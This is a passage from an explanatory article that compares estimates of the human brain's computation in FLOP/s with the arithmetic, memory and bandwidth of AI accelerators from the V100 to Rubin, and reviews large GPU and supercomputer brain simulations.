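For his low estimate, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>, he assumes ten times as much computation and 10% of the visual cortex. For his high estimate, 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, he assumes a thousand times as much and 1% of the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes visual input.

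These results overlap almost exactly with the range from counting synaptic events, but Carlsmith calls the two guesses "very made-up", so the match is little evidence for either range. Estimates well above 10<sup>17</sup> require assuming both that the network does less than a thousandth of the computation needed to match a person and that this task uses only about 1% of the primary visual cortex. He takes this as weak evidence that 10<sup>17</sup> isn't much too low as an upper figure.

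### Other comparisons by task

The engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He took neural networks that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text, and compared the computation each needed with the share of the brain he thought a similar task would occupy. Each comparison implied that a machine with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is 10 to 1,000 times as powerful as the brain, which would put the brain at 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. Drexler concludes more cautiously that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity.

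Using several tasks makes the result less dependent on any one of them. If the brain needs much more than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Drexler must have made a large error in the same direction for all three tasks. That could happen if he consistently overestimated the share of the brain each task uses, or if the networks do much less than people do when they see, listen or translate.

Ray Kurzweil made two estimates of this kind in 2005. For the first, he took a program that located sounds and scaled its computation up to the whole brain, which gave 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. The second used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10<sup>8</sup> calculations per second. That is 10,000 per neuron, ten times Moravec's figure, and comes to 10<sup>15</sup> for 100 billion neurons. In 2012, Kurzweil made another estimate from what he called pattern recognisers,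 units of the neocortex that he thought would each take 300,000 calculations per second to imitate. His total was again about 10<sup>14</sup>, which implies about 300 million of them.

### The limit set by energy

Physics puts a lower limit on the energy an ordinary computer needs. Landauer's principle, published by the physicist Rolf Landauer in 1961, gives the least energy it takes to erase one bit, a single 0 or 1:

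energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin. T is the temperature in kelvins, about 310 in the human body, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The result is 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most this many bits:

20 ÷ (3 × 10<sup>-21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second

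Sandberg published a higher limit in 2016, 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. He used 1.3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules per bit, which is the formula's result with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. The error changes the limit by a factor of only about two.

Converting bits to FLOP requires knowing how many bits a FLOP erases. An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one, and some information is lost because one can't recover the original two from the result. If each FLOP erases one bit, a perfect computer with the brain's energy supply could do 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. If each erases eight bits, as Carlsmith assumes for 8-bit numbers, the limit is about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The circuits that multiply numbers in today's chips erase many more bits in intermediate steps, which would lower the limit to about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

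These are upper limits because real hardware uses more than the minimum energy. But they apply to a computer that does ordinary FLOPs on 20 watts. They limit the FLOP/s needed to match a brain only if the brain erases at least as many bits as a computer would when doing the same work with ordinary FLOPs. Physics doesn't require this, because a machine can in theory do a computation of any complexity while erasing very few bits, if it keeps its intermediate results and later runs its steps backwards to clear them. If the brain did something similar, a computer might need more FLOP/s than these limits to match it.

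Several experts told Carlsmith they were quite confident that the brain needs far fewer FLOP/s than this limit. Some pointed to how much energy the brain's cells use. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times the physical minimum. If that applied to all of the brain's energy use, the brain would process only about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> bits per second.

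However, Kempes and colleagues (2017) found that cells use only about ten times the minimum energy when they assemble proteins. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than the energy limit, but he bases this partly on the experts' confidence and partly on the lower results of other methods.

### Why published totals differ so much

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects estimates ranging from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s. AI Impacts has not reviewed all of them and doubts that some are credible. Most of the spread comes from differences in how much of the brain's detail a computer is meant to reproduce.

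Kurzweil's 2005 estimates differ for this reason. He gave 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second for doing the brain's work, but 10<sup>19</sup> for a simulation detailed enough to preserve someone's personality. For the higher figure, he assumed 10<sup>14</sup> connections, each used about a hundred times a second or more, with a thousand calculations each time to cover what happens in the dendrites. If each connection instead carried one spike per second, the total would be 10<sup>17</sup>.

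In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what it would take to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computation needed at different levels of detail. Their estimates start at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a model that tracks only the average activity of neurons or groups of neurons. Simulating the spikes of individual neurons raises the estimate to 10<sup>18</sup>, though by Carlsmith's reading their method should have given 10<sup>19</sup> (10<sup>15</sup> elements, each updated a thousand times per second at 10 FLOP per update). Adding the electrical activity inside each cell raises it to 10<sup>22</sup>, and adding the cell's chemistry raises it to 10<sup>25</sup>. The most detailed level, which simulates the random behaviour of single molecules, requires 10<sup>43</sup>.

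Estimates by other researchers also rise with the level of detail. In 2002, the philosopher Paul Thagard treated each protein in the brain as a processor and estimated 10<sup>21</sup> calculations per second. In 2018, the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP/s.

| Estimate | What the computer reproduces | Operations per second |
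|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Detecting edges and motion, scaled up by volume | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Drexler | Recognising images, transcribing speech and translating, scaled up | At most 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Kurzweil, by task | Locating sounds or simulating part of the cerebellum, scaled up | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Carlsmith, from image recognition | Sorting images as well as a person, scaled up | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
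| Carlsmith, from retina networks | Spikes of ganglion cells, scaled up | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Kurzweil, for personality | Signals at every synapse, including effects in dendrites | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Spikes of individual neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Thagard | Activity of proteins | 10<sup>21</sup> |
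| Sandberg and Bostrom | Electrical activity inside cells | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Chemistry inside cells | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Markram | Molecules in real time | 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Random behaviour of single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |

The largest figures are far above the energy limit of 7 × 10<sup>21</sup>. They may still be correct estimates of the computation needed to simulate the brain, but we can't infer the brain's own computation from that, any more than we can infer a hurricane's from the computation used to forecast it. Carlsmith shows that the gap can be large even for a computer chip. The V100 has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The chip actually does about 10<sup>14</sup>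 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

Nobody knows how much detail a simulation of the brain needs. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants favoured a level between individual spikes and cell chemistry, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would take 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith warns that the attendees were probably not typical of their field. They were also discussing how to copy a brain, and a program that only has to match human abilities may need much less detail.

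### "Enough for" a brain and "equal to" a brain

Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain at its tasks, and he puts the probability that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is required below 10%. These are his own judgments, and he stresses that experts have reached no consensus. He assumes that the computer has enough memory, can move data quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, and runs the right software, which could be extremely difficult to create.

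Showing that some number of FLOP/s is enough doesn't show that a computer needs that many. Even if 100,000 bricks could do the job of Carlsmith's steel bridge, a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, a program might do the brain's work more efficiently than the brain does. Christiano expects such gains to be limited, because for at least some tasks the brain probably uses most of its resources about as efficiently as possible.

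To say that some number of FLOP/s is equal to a brain, one first has to choose what "equal" means. Carlsmith distinguishes four possibilities:

- It could mean the FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method. Studying the brain can show that some amount is enough, but not how much less would do.
- It could mean the FLOP/s needed to perform them in a brain-like way. The answer then depends on how closely the program has to resemble a brain, and there is no obvious place to draw the line.
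- It could mean the FLOP/s needed by a program that engineers could realistically create or train. This depends on their methods as well as on the brain.
- It could rest on some other analogy between brains and computers. Carlsmith thinks such analogies either reduce to one of the first two meanings or raise new questions of their own.

For this reason, he says that none of his figures is uniquely equivalent to the brain.

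In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sachin Sharma calculates how much computation a civilisation could run on its energy supply. To make the totals easier to picture, he converts them into numbers of brains, using 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s per brain. This is the middle of his range, and he cites research that counts synaptic events and allows for the large share of the brain's energy that goes into communication. He calls the figure a reference unit and doesn't claim that this much computing would reproduce a human mind. He considers the resulting numbers of brains accurate to within a factor of ten.

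In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Derek Shiller estimates how many AI systems with mind-like traits future hardware could support. He uses Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> because a proper assessment of the alternatives would need its own report. He also gives a lower figure, 10<sup>14</sup>, for the part of the brain involved in thought, arguing that much of the brain controls the body or handles sensation and movement, and that people born with only one hemisphere of the cortex can function normally.

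Carlsmith doubts that leaving out parts of the brain would reduce the computation needed by as much as a factor of ten. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but uses less than 10% of its energy, and tasks such as neurosurgery or calligraphy may depend on it. Carlsmith's estimate has to cover everything people can do, whereas Shiller's lower figure only has to cover what a mind needs.

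## How many neurons' worth of arithmetic does one accelerator do?

Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by an estimate for the brain gives a number of brains, and multiplying by 86 billion turns that into a number of neurons. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain, the figure Carlsmith prefers, an average neuron is worth about 11,600 FLOP/s:

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s ÷ 86 billion neurons ≈ 11,600 FLOP/s per neuron

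NVIDIA's H100 can do 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, that is the arithmetic of 85 billion neurons, or about one brain. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses the same estimate and reaches the same conclusion. One H100 equals 99 brains at the low end of Carlsmith's range (10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s per brain) and about 850 million neurons, or 1% of a brain, at the high end (10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s).

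Manufacturers publish several figures for each chip, and for the newest chips the highest is more than ten times the one used here. The chip's figure is therefore less certain than it looks next to the brain's.

### Why one chip has several peak rates

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some bits for its size (the exponent) and some for its digits (the mantissa). With fewer bits, a number takes up less memory and the circuits that multiply it can be smaller. NVIDIA's H100 chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers and stores them in half the space (NVIDIA, 2022). It has two 8-bit formats. One uses four bits for the exponent and three for the mantissa. The other uses five and two, so it covers a wider range of sizes but less precisely.

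*Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) reports that scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but neural networks lose little accuracy with much less precise ones. Chip designers have therefore added formats with fewer and fewer bits. The table gives peak rates in trillions of operations per second. A dash means the chip has no listed floating-point rate for that format.

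| Accelerator | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | – | – |
| A100 | 312 | 624 (whole numbers) | – |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | – |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

All of these chips are NVIDIA's except Google's TPU, or tensor processing unit. The Rubin generation began shipping in August 2026, and its figures come from NVIDIA's specifications. The TPU's figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Google has announced two successors, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed as "coming soon" in late August 2026. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives their 4-bit rates as 12,600 trillion FLOP/s for the version designed for training and 10,100 trillion for the one designed to run finished models.

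Much of the growth in these figures comes from narrower number formats. From the V100 to Rubin, the 16-bit rate rose 32-fold, but Rubin's 4-bit rate is 280 times the V100's 16-bit rate. NVIDIA's breakdown of the H100's gain over the A100 shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The H100 has 22% more processing units, each does twice as much per clock tick, and the clock runs about 1.3 times as fast, which together roughly triple the rate. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubled it again, giving the sixfold gain NVIDIA advertised.

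Chips with the same name can run at different rates. The H100 figures above are for the fastest version, which fits into a special socket. A version on a standard expansion card does about 757 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or three quarters as much.

### Operations that the chip skips

Manufacturers often advertise higher rates than those in the table. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. According to a footnote in the NVIDIA data sheet, these rates are "with sparsity", and the rates without it are half as high. Using the advertised rates would double the estimate for an H100 from one brain to two.

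Sparsity here means that two of every four neighbouring numbers in the network are zero. The chip stores the other two and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero. The advertised rate counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. The rate without this feature is called dense.

The sparse rate isn't always double the dense rate. For a server with eight B200s, NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) give 144 quadrillion FLOP/s sparse and 72 dense at 4 bits, or 18 and 9 per chip. For the later B300, NVIDIA gives 144 and 108, a ratio of 1.33. Rubin's most prominent figure is 50 quadrillion FLOP/s, which NVIDIA's specifications label as sparse. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain, one Rubin chip equals 50 brains by that figure, but four by its dense 16-bit rate.

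The H100's sparse rate doesn't suit a comparison with the brain. It relies on skipping two numbers in every four, whereas at one spike per second a synapse is idle for about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, and the set of active synapses keeps changing. If an H100 had to do a multiply-add for every synapse in every millisecond, simulating a brain would take 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, and the chip's dense rate would cover between 43 million and 430 million neurons.

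Dense rates apply only to multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, which NVIDIA's chips do in special circuits called tensor cores. According to Dongarra and colleagues, the B200 reaches 2,250 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers with its tensor cores but only 80 trillion with its other circuits. A program that imitated the brain without using large matrices would therefore have less than a tenth of a brain-equivalent, assuming 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain.

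### Which precision suits a synapse?

Using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers multiplies the number of neurons by four for the B200 and by almost nine for Rubin. The estimate therefore depends on how much numerical precision is needed to do the work of a synapse.

Carlsmith's guess of 8 bits is enough to cover all the estimates he reviews. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, which is too few for the highest estimate, that a synapse's strength can take at least 26 levels.

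However, the running total needs more precision than the weights added to it, because otherwise a small weight added to a large total can be lost in rounding. The H100 therefore multiplies 8-bit numbers but keeps the sum in 16 or 32 bits. A neuron may do something similar, if its voltage has more distinguishable levels than its synapses have strengths.

Learning makes it harder to estimate how much precision a program needs. If a weight can take only 16 values, the smallest possible change is about a fifteenth of its whole range, and a program that learns through many tiny corrections will round most of them to zero. Dongarra and colleagues describe how engineers train networks with a mixture of 8-, 16- and 32-bit numbers for reasons like this. The corrections vary especially widely in size, which is why the H100 has an 8-bit format with a longer exponent. Whether synapses have the same problem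 depends on how the brain learns. Synapses might change in a few large steps, or they might have hidden variables that change gradually, as in the model by Benna and Fusi. In the second case, counting the levels of strength at one moment would underestimate the precision a program needs.

The estimates for the brain don't settle which precision to use, because they count operations without fixing the number of bits. An addition for each arriving spike is one operation at any precision, so the same 10<sup>15</sup> can be compared with any column of the table whose numbers are precise enough. The 16-bit rate is the cautious choice. Using the 8-bit rate assumes that Carlsmith's guess about precision is right, and using the 4-bit rate assumes that synapses are simpler than the highest estimates suggest and that learning doesn't need finer steps.

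### From FLOP/s to neurons

This table converts dense peak rates into average neurons, at the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range.

| Accelerator and format | At 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s per brain | At 10<sup>15</sup> | At 10<sup>17</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 1.1 trillion | 11 billion | 110 million |
| A100, 16-bit | 2.7 trillion | 27 billion | 270 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 8.5 trillion | 85 billion | 850 million |
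| B200, 16-bit | 19 trillion | 190 billion | 1.9 billion |
| TPU7x, 16-bit | 20 trillion | 200 billion | 2 billion |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 34 trillion | 340 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 150 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 15 billion |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 300 trillion | 3 trillion | 30 billion |

At 16 bits, a Rubin chip equals four brains on the middle estimate, 400 on the lowest and 4% of one brain on the highest. At 4 bits, it equals 35 brains, 3,500 brains or about a third of one. Going from 16 bits to 4 raises the result by a factor of nine, and nine years of progress in chips, from the V100 to Rubin, the oldest and newest in the table, raised the 16-bit result by a factor of 32. Both factors are still much smaller than the factor of ten thousand between the lowest and highest estimates for the brain.

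The deep network that Beniaguev and his colleagues trained to imitate one pyramidal cell needs about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, which is more than Carlsmith's range allows per neuron. If every neuron took that much arithmetic, an H100 could match about 49,000 neurons and a Rubin chip, at 16 bits, about 200,000. But the network may do far more arithmetic than is needed to reproduce what a neuron does.

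### What chips achieve in practice

All the chip rates so far are peaks, which a chip reaches only if every arithmetic unit is busy on every tick. The share of the peak that a real program achieves is called utilisation. The brain's figure doesn't need adjusting for utilisation because it is based on the average firing rate, not the maximum.

Even programs that suit GPUs well fall short of the peak. Dongarra and colleagues measured how fast GPUs solve a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers, a task that consists mostly of multiplying matrices. The A100 reached 16.9 of its 19.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 87%. The H200, which has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but more memory, reached 42.6 of 67 trillion, or 64%.

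Small tasks run further below the chip's peak rate, because the chip needs time to start each one and fetch the data. According to Erdil, an A100 takes at least about 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices, however small. To get close to the peak rate, the multiplication has to last about 100 microseconds. In that time, the chip can do 31 billion FLOP, enough to multiply two matrices with about 2,500 rows and columns each. A program that splits its work into smaller pieces leaves much of the chip idle.

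Training a large language model involves matrices at least that large, but thousands of chips have to exchange results and sometimes wait for each other. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a utilisation of 38% to 43% on up to 16,000 H100s, or 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain, that is the arithmetic of 33 to 37 billion neurons, so two or three H100s would match one brain.

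Text generation uses much less of the peak because the chip spends most of its time reading parameters from memory. NVIDIA describes this phase as fundamentally limited by the memory system, even on Rubin. If an H100 writes one text at a time with a model stored in 16-bit numbers, it does two FLOP for each two-byte parameter it reads. Its memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can do at most 3.35 trillion FLOP/s. That is 0.3% of its peak, or the arithmetic of about 290 million neurons.

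Companies avoid most of this waste by generating many texts at once. One can get a rough idea of the utilisation they achieve from the cost. NVIDIA cites tests from April 2026 by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which an H100 ran OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-120B for about $0.09 per million tokens while each user received 66 tokens per second. If an hour on the chip costs $2 (an assumed round number), it must process about 22 million tokens in that hour, or 6,200 per second. The model uses about 5.1 billion parameters for each token, which takes 10.2 billion FLOP:

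6,200 tokens per second × 10.2 billion FLOP ≈ 63 trillion FLOP/s

This is about 6% of the H100's dense 16-bit peak. The true figure could be several times higher if the quoted cost covers only output tokens, and it also depends on the hourly price.

| Work done by an H100 | Trillion FLOP/s | Share of peak | Neurons at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit peak | 989 | 100% | 85 billion |
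| Training Llama 3 | 380 to 430 | 38% to 43% | 33 to 37 billion |
| Generating many texts (rough estimate) | 63 | 6% | 5 billion |
| Generating one text | 3.35 at most | 0.3% | 290 million |

Even with a fixed estimate for the brain, the same chip can therefore equal a whole brain or less than a hundredth of one. Claims about how many brains a company's chips equal nearly always use the chips' peak speed. For chips that mostly generate text, this could overstate the arithmetic they actually do by a factor of ten or more.

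### Which neurons?

The average neuron is a poor unit because hardly any real neurons are close to it. Most of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, which typically receive only about four main inputs each. A neuron in the neocortex has around 7,000 synapses, and a Purkinje cell can have 100,000.

Energy use gives one way to split the brain's arithmetic between regions. The cerebellum has 69 billion neurons but uses less than 10% of the brain's energy. If arithmetic is proportional to energy, and the whole brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, then a cerebellar neuron does at most about 1,450 FLOP/s on average. Even if the cerebral cortex did all the rest, its 16 billion neurons would do about 56,000 FLOP/s each. At its peak, an H100 would then do as much arithmetic as 680 billion cerebellar neurons or 18 billion cortical ones.

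The difference is even larger if one counts only synaptic events. At one spike per second and one FLOP per event, a cortical neuron with 7,000 synapses requires 7,000 FLOP/s and a granule cell with four inputs requires four. By this count, the same H100 equals 140 billion cortical neurons or about 250 trillion granule cells. The granule cell figure is thousands of times the number in a human brain.

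But a program must also work out when each cell fires. With Izhikevich's model, this takes 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, regardless of how many synapses the neuron has. This brings the totals to about 20,000 FLOP/s for the cortical neuron and 13,000 for the granule cell, so the H100 equals 49 billion cortical neurons or 76 billion granule cells. With this task included, the cortical neuron takes about 1.5 times as much work as the granule cell, down from 1,750 times. The number of neurons a chip equals therefore depends on which tasks are counted as well as on the kind of neuron.

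Comparisons with people make more sense as a fraction of a whole brain than as a neuron count. This avoids dividing the brain's work among different cells, but keeps all the uncertainty about the brain's total computation.

### Transistors are not neurons

The H100 has 80 billion transistors, which is close to the brain's 86 billion neurons only by coincidence. A transistor is a switch that turns a current on or off, and multiplying two numbers takes a great many of them. The H100's 132 processing units complete about 270,000 16-bit multiply-adds per clock tick, or one for every 300,000 or so transistors on the chip, though many of those transistors store data or control the chip. A single neuron combines signals from up to thousands of synapses, but does so far less often than a transistor can switch.

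The match also disappears with other chips. The V100 has 21.1 billion transistors, and Rubin has 336 billion, almost four times the number of neurons in a brain. Rubin has 16 times as many transistors as the V100, but its dense arithmetic rate is 32 times as high at 16 bits, and 280 times as high if Rubin runs at 4 bits and the V100 at 16. Transistor count therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much arithmetic a chip does, let alone how many neurons could do the same work.

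## How many neurons can a GPU store and simulate?

If the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, an H100 can do the arithmetic of 85 billion neurons. But a program that imitates a brain synapse by synapse also has to store the synapses, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per synapse, enough for an 8-bit weight, it can hold 80 billion synapses. A brain with 10<sup>14</sup> synapses has 1,250 times as many, or about 1,160 per neuron. The chip therefore has room for about 69 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the 85 billion whose arithmetic it can do.

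Memory bandwidth is another limit. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read all 80 billion synapses about 42 times a second. That is more than enough if the program reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, because the average synapse receives at most about one spike per second. If the program reads every synapse every millisecond, it needs 80 terabytes per second to keep up with the brain, so the simulation runs 24 times slower than the brain.

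The newest chips have more memory, but still far too little for a whole brain. According to NVIDIA's specifications, Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. At one byte per synapse, it can store 288 billion synapses, enough for about 250 million neurons, and read them all 76 times a second. Storing the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would take about 350 of these chips.

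| Accelerator | Memory | Neurons that fit in memory | Neurons the bandwidth allows | Neurons the arithmetic allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16 GB | 14 million | 770 million | 11 billion |
| H100 | 80 GB | 69 million | 2.9 billion | 85 billion |
| H200 | 141 GB | 120 million | 4.1 billion | 85 billion |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 250 million | 19 billion | 340 billion |

The bandwidth column assumes that every neuron fires once a second and that each synaptic event requires reading one byte. The last column uses dense 16-bit rates and assumes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain. If the brain has 10<sup>15</sup> synapses instead of 10<sup>14</sup>, the values in the memory and bandwidth columns fall by a factor of ten.

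Arithmetic speed has long grown faster than memory bandwidth. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, peak FLOP/s have tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory bandwidth and 29-fold for the links. The gap has widened more slowly for AI chips. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew 32-fold, memory bandwidth 24-fold and memory capacity 18-fold.

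### How much memory a synapse needs

One byte per synapse is optimistic, because a program must also record which neurons the synapse connects. Giving each of 86 billion neurons its own number takes 37 bits, compared with eight for the weight. Programs save space by grouping synapses by their sending neuron and by using shorter numbers within each part of the network. Even so, a synapse in a simulation typically takes at least 32 bits, or four bytes, according to *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity* (Knight and Nowotny, 2020). At four bytes per synapse, an H100 can hold only 17 million average neurons, and a whole brain takes 5,000 H100s.

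Simulating learning takes even more memory. When a neuron fires, many learning rules change its incoming synapses. To find those synapses quickly, the program needs a second list of connections, sorted by receiving neuron. In GeNN, the simulation software that Knight and Nowotny develop, this second list doubles the memory used for connections.

Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate of the storage needed to emulate a human brain is 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 625 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 7,800 H100s. Their highest is 10<sup>28</sup> bits, for a simulation that tracks far more than weights and connections.

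A program doesn't have to store synapses that it generates at random. It can store just the formula and the random number generator's starting number, and recreate a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) notes that GeNN can simulate millions of neurons on one GPU this way. But this works only while the synapses don't change. Once a network has learned something, its weights depend on its experience, and the program has to store them.

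### A cubic millimetre of cortex on one GPU

Simulations show how much of this capacity a program can use. Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, simulated a cubic millimetre of sensory cortex on a single V100. The model has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each neuron adds up its inputs, loses some of its charge over time, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The connections are random, but their density between each pair of cell groups follows anatomical studies. The results differed from those of an established simulator by about as much as that simulator's own results differed between two runs with different random numbers.

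Simulating ten seconds of activity took 22 seconds, 2.2 times as long as the brain would take. This was faster than any published run of the same model at the time. A cluster of ordinary processors had taken three times as long as the brain would, and SpiNNaker, a computer designed to simulate neurons, 20 times.

By arithmetic alone, a V100 equals 11 billion neurons, about 140,000 times as many as in this model. The difference arises because the chip has too little to do at once. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and each step needs the result of the one before. Golosio and colleagues estimate that a patch of cortex this size produces up to a billion synaptic events per second, or about 100,000 per step. The V100 took 220 microseconds for each step, long enough for 3 billion floating-point operations. In each step, the program also had to start several small tasks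 on the chip and copy the spikes to the main computer. Lack of memory doesn't explain the difference, because the model also ran on a gaming card with only four gigabytes.

At a billion events per simulated second, the V100 handled about 450 million events per second of real time. The chip could do 14 trillion ordinary 32-bit FLOP/s, enough for about 31,000 FLOP per event.

### From a monkey's visual cortex to a human brain

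Larger simulations need many chips, which have to exchange spikes. Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex, using one V100 for each area. The model represents each area by a patch of one square millimetre and has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses in total. It ran about 15 times slower than the brain.

They also tested a simpler random network on up to 1,024 A100s, with 225,000 neurons and 2.53 billion synapses per chip. On all 1,024 chips, the network had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. Each chip had 64 gigabytes of memory, or about 25 bytes per synapse, although not all of that went to synapses. From these tests, they estimate that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, roughly as many as a human cortex has.

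*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,012 GPUs. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, about half of 10<sup>14</sup>. The simulation ran 65 times slower than a brain when neurons fired about seven times a second, 79 times slower at 15 spikes per second, and 119 times slower at 30. More than quadrupling the firing rate less than doubled the running time, so much of the work must be independent of how often neurons fire. Extending the trend down to one spike per second suggests that the simulation would still run around 50 times slower than a brain.

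*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives the hardware's combined peak as 126 quadrillion FLOP/s. That equals 126 brains at the middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain, yet the machine took 65 seconds to simulate one second of a brain with half the synapses of a human one. In those 65 seconds, it could have done about 8,200 times as much arithmetic as the estimate allows for one second of brain activity. It had 224 terabytes of GPU memory, or about 4.7 bytes per simulated synapse. Golosio and colleagues note that the program did not store individual synapses.

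The largest run so far used ordinary processors instead of GPUs. In September 2026, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The researchers based the connections between regions on brain scans. To save memory, the program can recreate synapses when it needs them. It ran on 18,432 computers (nodes), each with a peak of 120.6 trillion FLOP/s, and sustained 24.4 quadrillion FLOP/s, about 1% of their combined peak.

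The table shows how many neurons each simulation placed on one GPU or node.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Neurons per GPU or node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic millimetre of cortex, 2018 | 77,169 | 0.3 billion | 1 GPU | 77,169 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | 129,000 |
| Random network, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 1,024 GPUs | 225,000 |
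| Human brain, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 6.1 million |
| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | 4.7 million |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 62 |

The mouse simulation, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, has so few neurons per node because it models each cell in much more detail. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 quadrillion FLOP/s, or about 810 million FLOP/s per neuron. That is 70,000 times the average per neuron if the whole human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The number of neurons a machine can simulate therefore depends at least as much on the model as on the hardware.

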